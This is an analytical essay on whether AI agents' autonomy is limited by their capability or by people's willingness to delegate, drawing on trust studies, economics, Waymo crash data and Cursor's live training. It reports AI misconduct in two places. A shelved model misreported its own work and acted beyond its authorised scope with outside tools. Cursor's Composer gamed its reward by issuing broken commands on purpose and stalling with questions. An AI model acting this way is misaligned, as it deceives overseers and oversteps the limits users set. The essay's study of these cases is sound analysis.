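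Before seeing any of the assistant's answers, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation expected it to be about eight points more accurate. Two users can therefore have very different expectations of the same agent before either has any evidence.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examines how people judge a new version of an agent. Its 280 participants trained a simple agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers then offered a changed agent that matched the corrections more closely. Some participants received every change automatically, while the others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. In the first group, the new agent had a better average score over 18 grids in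 only 65% of cases.

When the change had made the agent worse, participants' success in picking the better agent depended heavily on the demonstration. Those who saw both agents on the grid where they had given their corrections chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the grid on which the two agents differed most. Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's tendency to assume that their feedback has helped. This is the opposite of aversion, since participants gave too much credit to a new version that performed well on a familiar example.

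At the end, each participant chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, with a bonus that depended on the score. Among participants who had watched the grids chosen to reveal the most about the agent's quality, those who handed over the game had better agents than those who kept it. Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups. Agents that collect balls on a grid differ greatly from Claude Code, and the participants were not experts, so the percentages won't carry over. But the programmer also has to judge her agent's quality whenever its developer releases an update, and nobody chooses the most revealing examples for her.

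Willingness to delegate does not follow reliability alone. Dizon and colleagues found that people who used the same agent for the same jobs differed in how much they delegated. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 small jobs on a website, such as writing a post, inspecting a role's permissions or deleting a user. Of these students, 25 could click through the pages or ask an AI assistant, 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and 23 had no assistant. Among the 50 who had one, differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it. The instruction raised use only modestly, and some participants who received it hardly used the assistant.

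The students also used the assistant about as often for deleting things as for reading them, although deleting is riskier. Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive, because counting chat messages can't show whether people took more care over the risky jobs. Another explanation follows from the threshold formula. Deleting a made-up user from a laboratory's website does a student no harm, so L was close to zero for all sixteen jobs and there was no reason to treat them differently. The website also jumped to the changed page after most actions, so checking took almost no effort.

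The study can't show why individuals differed. The researchers hypothesise that people differ in their general disposition to trust machines, but they did not measure this. Some students may have mistakenly doubted the assistant, while others may have preferred clicking to typing. A log of behaviour does not distinguish such a mistaken belief from a preference.

People seem to delegate more to an agent the longer they use it, though the evidence is limited. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built an agent that organises a series of university seminars by emailing speakers, chasing those who don't reply and resolving date clashes. Ten people used it over two days in a simulation. They grew more comfortable with handing over tasks and relied on the agent more, but they still wanted control when something unexpected came up, such as a professor asking to speak by video. The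 agent also got better at the job over those two days, because it stores its user's corrections as rules. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether participants relied on it more because they had become more willing to delegate or because the agent had improved.

Real developers can use an agent all day but delegate little to it, like the programmer in Manual mode. V and colleagues cite a survey of 410 software developers in which even daily users initially accepted few of an AI's suggestions.

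Most of this research is also limited because participants chose between using the AI and doing the job by hand, while autonomy depends on whether people accept the AI's work without checking it. A programmer who codes worse than the agent may still be right to review its code.

Even so, the experiments support a modest version of the claim that trust follows reliability. Reliability changes people's beliefs, though slowly and noisily, and those beliefs change how much they delegate. Differences between people are too large for reliability alone to explain.

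### Whose willingness counts

People other than the programmer can also refuse to let an agent act alone. Her employer can forbid agents to work on the payment system, the agent's developer can withhold a model or build in points where the agent must stop, and a regulator can require a human signature. The agent can act without review only if everyone with a veto allows it, so the most reluctant of them sets the limit on its autonomy.

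The programmer, her employer and a regulator may disagree even when they share the same view of the agent, because they stand to gain and lose different things. The employer pays for the programmer's time and keeps the savings when she stops reviewing, while she takes the blame for a failure. In the earlier example, the firm's threshold was 95% and hers was 98%, so if the agent succeeds 97% of the time, she will keep reviewing its work although the firm would prefer that she stop. If the employer instead bore the whole loss and the programmer saved herself an hour of dull reading, she would stop reviewing too soon. A regulator also has to count harm to people outside the firm, such as customers whose cards are charged twice. If it demands human review at any success rate, the reason may be that it cannot observe the rate in each firm, even though the demand looks like a pure preference.

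These parties also see different records. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 jobs. A programmer who gives it ten jobs a week would expect to see the problem about once in 19 years. An employer with 3,000 such programmers would see it about three times a week, and a developer whose agents do a million jobs a day would see it about a hundred times a day. A developer that is more cautious than its users may therefore know about failures that they couldn't have learned about from their own experience.

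V and colleagues distinguish an individual programmer's trust from an organisation's, and give the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a programmer reads the patch before accepting it, its correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the damage from a failure matters most, since nobody will notice a subtle error until it causes trouble in use. People asked whether they trust "the agent" could have either arrangement in mind.

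Systems with several agents add a third relationship, in which one agent relies on another. A programmer may approve a design that one agent wrote and never reread it, while a second agent writes code from it and a third tests the code. She has then delegated more than she decided to. Five agents that each succeed 97% of the time all meet her 95% threshold, but if they work in sequence and nobody catches errors along the way, the whole chain succeeds only about 86% of the time.

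### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The fullest account is Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools or services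 even when this might be unsafe.

One can describe this as a limit on willingness, because OpenAI chose not to let people use a model that could do more unaided than any of its earlier models.

One can also describe it as a limit on capability, if staying within bounds is part of the job. Some of GPT-6.1 Astra's successes on a test that scores only the finished result become failures if the test also requires the agent to use permitted means, so its measured capability falls.

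The model was probably able to stay within its limits, though. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. If GPT-6.1 Astra was similar, the fault was in its tendencies, and a cleverer version could easily have the same fault. "Capability" is a poor word for such a fault, although it is still a property of the model and not of its potential users. It belongs under reliability, which includes how limited the harm is when an agent fails.

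OpenAI's refusal therefore looks like justified caution by a developer. The company was probably not acting on a mistaken belief, because it had test results and the decision went against its commercial interest. It also does not seem to have had a standing preference against releasing such a model, since it had scheduled one for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, as a company would with a defect in its product.

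The threshold formula needs a small extension because a botched spreadsheet does far less harm than an intrusion into somebody else's computer. Review is worth its price when the costs of all possible failures, each multiplied by its probability, add up to more than v. In an invented example, an agent botches 3% of its jobs at $200 each, and in one job in a thousand it misuses an outside service at a cost of $50,000. Botched work then costs an average of $6 per job, and misuse costs $50. If a review costs $10, the agent should not run unreviewed, even if its ordinary success rate rises to 100%. Greater ability could even make matters worse if it allowed the agent to do more damage when it overstepped.

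The stakes also depend on where the model is used. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This fits the formula, because a released model fails in many places at once and in front of people who cannot inspect it. After a summer of security incidents, another failure may also have been more damaging to the company's reputation. An outsider can't tell how much of the decision came from the test results and how much from the higher stakes, because the accounts give neither the model's scores nor the bar it missed.

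The dishonesty is harder to deal with than an ordinary fault because it makes the record that users base their trust on unreliable. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and hides half of its failures. A user who relies on its reports will calculate a success rate of 95%, and after enough jobs she will be confident in the wrong figure. In the terms of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, both the model's integrity and its ability were in doubt, and doubts about integrity make evidence of ability less useful. OpenAI could not sensibly have released the model and left each user to set her own threshold.

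Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task meets some friction. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. An agent that stops at every obstacle to ask for permission is safer to leave unattended than one that never stops, but it gets less done while the programmer is away. If training moves a model along this trade-off, the same adjustment changes both how much the model can finish and how much people should let it do unsupervised.

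OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it had shelved the earlier model, but the release does not settle the matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the shelving as a step to establish stronger safeguards, and adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover professional work, such as analysing spreadsheets and drafting legal documents, and do not measure whether the model stays within its authorised scope. Three different changes could explain the launch. The new model may be more reliable at staying within its scope than the one OpenAI shelved. It may also behave much the same, with stronger safeguards reducing the harm its failures can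 cause. Or OpenAI may have become more willing to delegate, accepting a risk in November that it had refused in September.

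## What it means for one factor to be the limit

The three explanations for OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra differ, even if no outsider can tell which is true. That suggests that capability and willingness are separate, but separating them could mean defining them differently, so that someone could measure one without the other. It could also mean identifying which of them is holding an agent back at a given moment, or working out how much of the growth in autonomy over several years came from better agents and how much from more willing people. Being able to do one of these doesn't imply being able to do the others.

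### Defining the two apart

Capability and willingness to delegate are fairly easy to define separately. METR can measure what an agent completes without asking whether anyone would let it work alone, and a survey can measure what people would allow without running an agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) presents such a survey, covering everyday life as well as work. For each scenario, respondents rate their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, and state how far they want the AI to lead. They also state how much human collaboration they think the task requires, and whether automation would take away the fulfilment of doing it themselves. Someone who wants the AI to lead may be assuming that it can, so the answers partly reflect beliefs about capability. But a change in the agent's actual capability would not affect the answers unless respondents knew about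 it.

Autonomy differs from both capability and willingness to delegate. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, Feng and colleagues argue that a designer can set autonomy independently of capability. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent with few tools and no supervision, which can do little but does it alone. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback can do a lot with little autonomy.

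Two things can be defined separately and still vary together. For example, taller people tend to weigh more.

### The binding limit

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) offers a useful definition of a limit from economics. To help governments choose among many possible reforms, it measures each obstacle by how much welfare would rise if that obstacle were reduced slightly, leaving aside any effect on the others. The most binding constraints have the highest values, and an obstacle that does not bind has a value of zero.

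The *binding limit* on an agent's autonomy is the factor that, if relaxed slightly while the other stayed the same, would raise autonomy now. It need not be the factor that falls furthest short of some ideal. Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a country with very high taxes on foreign borrowing, where abolishing the taxes may do almost nothing for growth if the country has enough savings but too little demand for investment. Similarly, an agent may be far less capable than a human employee, as Patel argues, but making it slightly more capable might not raise its autonomy now.

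Relaxing a binding limit isn't always a good idea. A programmer who overestimates her agent may already leave it alone for too long. Her permission is the limit, because the agent would have more autonomy if she left it alone for longer, but she should be checking on it sooner. Similarly, in economics, cutting a tariff on parts can make a country worse off if a tariff on the finished goods remains.

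### Minimum, product and sum

Whether there is a single limit depends on how the two factors combine. Suppose that an agent can run for 300 minutes before it goes wrong, and the programmer lets it run for 45 before she checks its work. Its unsupervised run is the smaller of the two numbers:

autonomy = min(ability, permission) = min(300, 45) = 45 minutes

If the agent's ability rises by 10%, to 330 minutes, it still runs for 45 minutes, whereas a 10% rise in the time she allows extends the run to 49.5 minutes. Permission is the binding limit until she allows 300 minutes.

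In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compares METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, with the length of Claude Code's turns, each of which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. In early January, only one in a thousand turns lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign of a deployment overhang, but cautions that the figures are not directly comparable because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a human.

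A 45-minute turn doesn't show that the user would have allowed only 45 minutes, either. Turns also end when the agent finishes or asks a question. A user who would have allowed four hours may have had a job that took 45 minutes. The length of the job is then a third number in the minimum, and neither a more capable agent nor a more trusting user would have made the run longer.

Under the minimum rule, neither factor meets the definition of the binding limit when the two are equal. If the agent can run for 45 minutes and the programmer allows exactly 45, raising either number alone would not lengthen the run, although lowering either would shorten it.

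The factors may instead multiply. Suppose an agent could do 200 of a firm's tasks, and staff let it do 30% of them without review, so it does 60 alone. If the agent could do 10% more tasks, it would do 66 alone (220 × 30%), and if staff handed over a 10% larger share, it would also do 66 (200 × 33%). Increasing either factor has the same effect, so it makes no sense to call one of them *the* limit.

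The tie depends on comparing percentage changes. One more feasible task adds 0.3 of a task to the total, and one more percentage point of permission adds two, but there is no basis for treating one task as equivalent to one percentage point. The firm may still have a good reason to work on permission first, based on the time and effort each change takes. For instance, a morning's training might raise the share to 33%, while a better model is a year away.

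The two factors have equal effects today but different room to grow. The share of feasible tasks that staff delegate can't exceed 100%, so greater willingness can take this firm from 60 delegated tasks to 200 at most. Ability has no such ceiling, but the newly feasible tasks may be riskier than the old ones, so staff may delegate a smaller share of them. If they handed over only 10% of the 20 extra tasks, the gain would be two tasks instead of six.

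Adding ability and permission together describes agents poorly, because each factor would then contribute the same amount regardless of the other. If ability contributed 40 tasks and permission 20, it would be easy to assign ability two-thirds of the total, but an agent that nobody allowed to act would still do 40 tasks on its own.

### Many tasks at once

The minimum and the product are the same rule for a single task. Ability is 1 if the agent can do the task and 0 if it can't, and permission is 1 if people let it do the task and 0 if they don't. The agent does the task alone only if both are 1, and the smaller of the two always equals their product. Across a firm's tasks, the number the agent does alone is the number it can do times the share of those that people hand over. So a firm can have no single limit even though many of its individual tasks have one.

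The answer for the whole economy is therefore the share of tasks that each factor limits. Suppose there are 100 tasks that agents don't yet do alone, and that agents lack only the ability to do 60 of them and only the permission to do the other 40. Someone who says that the models aren't good enough and someone who says that people won't let them work can each give dozens of true examples. They disagree about the shares, and can settle that only by counting the tasks of each kind.

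Counting the tasks each factor blocks doesn't fully show how much that factor limits autonomy. Suppose 100 tasks are blocked, 60 because agents lack the ability and the other 40 only because they lack permission. If 20 of the 60 lack permission as well, better models alone would unblock 40 tasks, more permission alone would unblock a different 40, and the last 20 would need both. Tasks also differ in length. If the 60 lack only ability and take an hour each, while the other 40 take ten hours each, lack of permission blocks 400 of the 460 hours of work, or 87%. The count also doesn't show what a small improvement would do. If 57 of the 60 tasks are far beyond today's agents, a slightly better model would unblock only three.

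### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

One might still ask what percentage of an agent's existing autonomy is due to its ability. Some questions of this form have answers. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010; first published in 1988) considers whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Each force would exist without the other, and the two add up. If gravity pulls with three units of force and electricity with one in the same direction, gravity provides three-quarters of the acceleration.

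The same method fails for agents because an agent needs both ability and permission to have any autonomy. Each factor alone contributes zero tasks, but together they give 60.

This problem also arises in the debate over nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) objected to the usual ways of dividing a human trait between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, he writes, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting each man's bricks. But if one only makes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to divide a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

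Researchers often try to avoid the difficulty by studying differences. *Analysis of variance* divides the variation across a population into parts associated with one factor, with the other, and with their interaction. Lewontin objected that the result depends on who is in the population. If everyone has the same version of a gene, that gene accounts for none of the variation, even if it strongly affects the trait.

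In Dizon and colleagues' study of undergraduates, about half of the variation in use came from differences between the students. None came from differences in the assistant's ability, because all the students had the same assistant. The study therefore can't show whether a better assistant would have changed their behaviour, though a reader could easily take the result to mean that ability didn't matter.

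Lewontin recommends studying what he calls the *norm of reaction*, which is a table of the outcome for every combination of the factors. For the firm in the product example, part of the table looks like this:

| Tasks the agent can do | Staff hand over 30% | Staff hand over 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 done alone | 120 done alone |
| 400 | 120 done alone | 240 done alone |

The table shows another of Lewontin's points, that removing one source of variation can increase the total. Suppose half of all firms hand over 30% of the tasks their model can do and half hand over 60%. In each group, nine in ten firms use the 200-task model and the rest use the 400-task model. The standard deviation across firms is about 44 tasks. If every firm switches to the 400-task model, their models no longer differ in ability, but the standard deviation rises to 60 because the better model widens the gap between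 cautious and bold firms.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, even when shares make no sense for an individual, but considers analysis of variance the wrong tool for measuring this. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) complains that Lewontin's examples don't clearly distinguish an effect from a measurable factor. The same confusion could arise with AI agents. A difference between two firms' results may come from a cautious manager, old software or a missing password, so it isn't enough to establish a difference in willingness to delegate.

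Growth over time raises the same difficulty. Suppose that ability and permission both double over three years, taking the firm from 60 tasks to 240. Whichever doubles first adds 60 tasks, and the other then adds 120. Ability therefore gets a third of the credit if it doubles first and two-thirds if it doubles second. If the two rise together, there is no order to determine the split.

Logarithms partly solve this problem because they turn a product into a sum. The total quadrupled and each factor doubled, so each accounts for half of the proportional growth (ln 4 = ln 2 + ln 2). Lewontin allows for this kind of exception, accepting that analysis of variance can recover real causal relations when effects simply add. But the calculation doesn't explain why the share doubled. If the staff handed over more because the agents had become more reliable, it attributes to permission growth that ability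 caused. Under a minimum rule, the growth can't be divided this way at all. If ability and permission both rise from 45 minutes to 90, neither rise alone would have added any time.

Lewontin blames the debate over nature and nurture on a confusion between choosing among alternative causes and dividing an effect among causes that act together. The debate over AI agents risks the same confusion. If we ask whether a particular run ended because the agent broke something or because the programmer stepped in, we are choosing between alternatives, and the question usually has an answer. But if we ask how much of three years' growth is due to the agents and how much to their users, we are trying to divide the growth between causes that acted together.

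### The inseparability argument

There is also a more ambitious argument, which would rule out even the modest claim that permission is the limit this afternoon:

1. People's willingness to delegate depends on how reliable the agent is.
2. The agent's reliability depends on how much people use it.
3. The design of the product changes both.
4. Therefore, there is no fact about which of the two limits autonomy.

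The experiments on trust support at least a modest form of the first premise. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which features of the system, such as its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the person or the surroundings. Most such research concerns systems that recommend something. When an agent sends an email, its user must also judge whether it should have acted, so the result may not fully apply to agents. The second premise is plausible because developers learn from records of their agents' work. The third fits Anthropic's conclusion that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

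Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Supply and demand also influence each other. Cheap coffee leads more people to drink coffee, which gives farmers a reason to plant more trees. A café chain can increase demand by advertising and supply by offering growers long contracts. Supply and demand are still distinct, and they have different effects. A frost that kills coffee trees raises the price and reduces the amount sold, while a fashion for coffee raises both.

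The influences take time, which is why they don't merge the two things. This year's coffee comes from trees that farmers planted years ago, whatever people decide to drink tomorrow. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, describes work with AI in a similar way. The *state*, X, includes what the people and the AI can do and how far people rely on it. The *architecture*, I, is how someone has organised the work, including who may use the AI and who makes which decisions. Today's state and architecture, along with chance (ε), produce tomorrow's state:

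X(t+1) = F(X(t), I(t), ε(t+1))

Ability and reliance can affect each other in every period, but each still has its own value at any given time. Heydari suggests trying to undo something to distinguish state from architecture. A manager can take a task away from the AI at once, but can't immediately restore the skill of the person who used to do it.

The argument does expose a weakness in the definition of a binding limit, which requires the other factor to stay the same. The programmer's 45 minutes may be a consequence of the agent's record. Suppose the agent improves by 10%, she notices, and she starts allowing it 60 minutes. Hausmann and colleagues allow for such side effects by adding them to the direct effect:

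total effect of better ability = direct effect (0 minutes) + effect through permission (15 minutes)

Raising her permission by 10% would have added only 4.5 minutes. So permission is the binding limit, even though improving the agent is the better way to get more autonomy.

Economists avoid a similar confusion by distinguishing demand from the quantity demanded. When a good harvest makes coffee cheaper, people buy more of it, but demand hasn't changed, because demand is the schedule of how much they would buy at each price. We can treat willingness as a schedule of how long the programmer would leave the agent alone at each success rate she might observe. A better record moves her along this schedule without changing her willingness, whereas the schedule itself would change if a rule made her personally liable for double charges.

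"Holding willingness fixed" can therefore mean two things. If her 45 minutes stay fixed, permission is the limit, which is the relevant answer for this afternoon. If her schedule stays fixed and she has time to notice improvements, ability is the limit, because a better agent would get more time. The two readings give different answers when her refusal is justified caution, but on both, permission is the limit for someone who would refuse even a flawless agent.

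The inseparability argument therefore does not rule out defining capability and willingness separately, or one of them being the limit at a given moment. Identifying the limit in an actual case takes more evidence than usage records, which show only the combined result of the two factors, much as sales figures show only the combined result of supply and demand.

The argument is much stronger against dividing several years' growth between the two factors, because over a longer period more of each factor's change comes from the other. One can still ask what would have happened if one factor had stopped changing, but Heydari insists that such comparisons must let each alternative produce its own history. Suppose that the firm's agents had stayed at 200 feasible tasks for the three years. If the permitted share had doubled anyway, they would now do 120 tasks alone instead of 240. But if the staff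 had not seen the agents improve, they might have raised the share only to 40%, which gives 80. Stopping the growth of permission instead would also reduce the number of tasks done alone, and the two losses need not add up to the 180 tasks that the firm gained.

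## How use in the field improves reliability, and what is never tried

Developers began letting self-driving cars onto public roads in stages, while still improving them, before AI agents existed. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses these cars to explain how use improves reliability and how reliability allows wider use. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gave engineers better data for improving the technology. The improved cars could then drive in harder conditions.

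AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades. A lost game of chess harms nobody, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, but a car's mistake can kill somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limits how much bigger each round of the loop can be than the last, which is part of why they forecast that change will take decades. They think the limit is looser for agents that book travel or answer customers, but that mistakes there are still serious enough to make learning from live use difficult.

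### How the rounds grew for self-driving cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now runs robotaxis in 15 American cities. Its test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, when developers almost always kept a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. The cars drove more miles without a driver in those nine months than in all the years before.

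Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used legally required crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers, and other researchers can download the data.

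The figures are consistent with a feedback loop between use and reliability, but they don't prove it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) notes that Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, while its fleet grew. The driving data may have made the cars safer, or better sensors and better machine learning may have made them safer and Waymo expanded as a result.

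A company that starts later may not have to repeat the slow early rounds. Tesla's robotaxis reached 10 million miles in about a year and a half, although Kothari cautions that Tesla may be counting miles driven with a supervisor, and that most of its robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where there are fewer restrictions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes how Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says that it tried such systems and that, on their own, they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo may be right, but it also has the most driving data and so an interest in that data remaining an advantage.

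### How many clean runs it takes

Safety slows the loop partly because rare failures take so long to measure. Suppose an agent completes each run with probability R. The chance that it gets through n runs without a single failure is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs a clean record so long that an agent failing exactly that often would produce it only 5% of the time:

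0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

One failure along the way raises the number of runs needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. The programmer who gives her agent ten jobs a week would need nearly six years to collect 3,000 clean runs. The 999 straight successes that brought her expected success rate to 99.9% aren't enough, because they leave a 37% chance that the true rate is lower. A developer whose agents do a million jobs a day collects 3,000 runs in under five minutes, though somebody or something still has to check whether they succeeded.

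In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. Since no fleet is perfect, they also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about 500 years.

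Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of the smaller figure, and the company says it still has too few to test deaths separately. At its recent pace of about 16 million miles a month, Waymo would need more than fifty years to drive 11 billion. A fleet much safer than human drivers would need far fewer miles, because large differences are easier to detect. For the same reason, and because injuries are more common than deaths, Waymo can already make a strong case about injuries. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test for injuries would need only 3.9 million miles without one.

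RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. A regulator who demanded proof from driving alone before granting permission would never get it, because the cars need permission to do that much driving. In practice, developers start with a human at the wheel, watch the more common kinds of crash and gradually move into harder conditions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes an internal committee and board that check the remaining risk against preset targets before the cars enter a new environment.

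### Coding agents that learn from live use

Software gives developers much faster rounds of feedback. In the code editor Cursor, a model called Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on what users accept and reject. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

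In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by speaking up only when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. The method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new ones. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes between an hour and a half and two hours.

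The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost unchanged, about 1% higher (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the gain came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected. The model became more reliable but not noticeably more useful in total, though this is still an improvement for users who are tired of being interrupted.

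Cursor's Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it hasn't got worse. In a comparison between versions, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, and Cursor, which sells the product, reports them without margins of error. But the company could repeat the cycle several times a day, so small gains would add up.

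Live training also taught Composer to avoid penalties in ways Cursor didn't intend. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of sessions with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. An agent that learns to ask more questions acts less autonomously, so a flaw in the reward reduced Composer's autonomy without any change in its ability or in anyone's trust in it.

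Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs. Users now usually react within an hour, but someone who leaves an agent working in the background may return only every few hours. Her verdicts will be fewer but clearer, because she judges finished results. If she stops checking altogether, many failures will not appear in the data. The programmer in Manual mode may therefore teach the developer more per job than a colleague who lets the agent run. So an agent's reliability can depend on how much people use it but not on how much autonomy they give it.

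### What developers learn without outside users

Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues say that this has worked very well. These simulations can be realistic because a program runs much the same way in a copy of a computer as in the original. According to Cursor's Federico Cassano, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, they have to be very realistic because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake. Users are much harder to simulate, so live data mainly add the reactions of real people who know what they wanted and are annoyed when they don't get it.

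A laboratory can also have its own employees use its agents. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff use Codex, so the company can repeatedly find and fix faults before anyone outside lets the agent do any work. This weakens the claim that agents can become more reliable only once customers are willing to delegate to them.

Neither substitute covers everything. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The stored records included those prescriptions, but on the ward the tool had to predict sepsis before a doctor had prescribed anything for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so agents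 may have to learn it separately in each one. Patel's laboratory, which has its own way of preparing slides, would be an example. Privacy is another barrier, because a hospital may be unwilling or unable to send its records to an AI company.

Waymo relies heavily on simulation for rare events. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful because real driving cannot yet provide evidence about deaths. Despite the simulated driving, Waymo's cars still drove into closed construction zones on real freeways.

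Developers of coding agents, then, seem to depend fairly little on outside users, because they can simulate most of the work, check much of it with automatic tests and try the rest on their own staff. Outside use should matter more where the environment is hard to copy or success depends on someone's judgement, as in a law firm or a hospital.

### The developer's data and everyone else's evidence

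Use produces data that improve the agent and evidence that changes what people believe about it. The developer gets most of the data. Users, newspapers and regulators see the evidence in pieces, and it can look worse while the agent gets better. Crashes involving Waymo's taxis tripled in Los Angeles County last year, according to the Los Angeles Times, because there were many more taxis. A resident who notices the crashes but not the increase in miles driven would reasonably feel that the cars are becoming more dangerous.

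Rapid improvement also makes evidence outdated. Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its software, because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions about any one version. Most of its record therefore comes from cars that behaved somewhat differently from those now on the road. The problem is more extreme with Composer. At one release every five hours, Cursor could replace the model 67 times in the two weeks our programmer needed to justify a 95% threshold. She has to assume that each new version is at least as good as the last, which the company's tests make likely but not certain.

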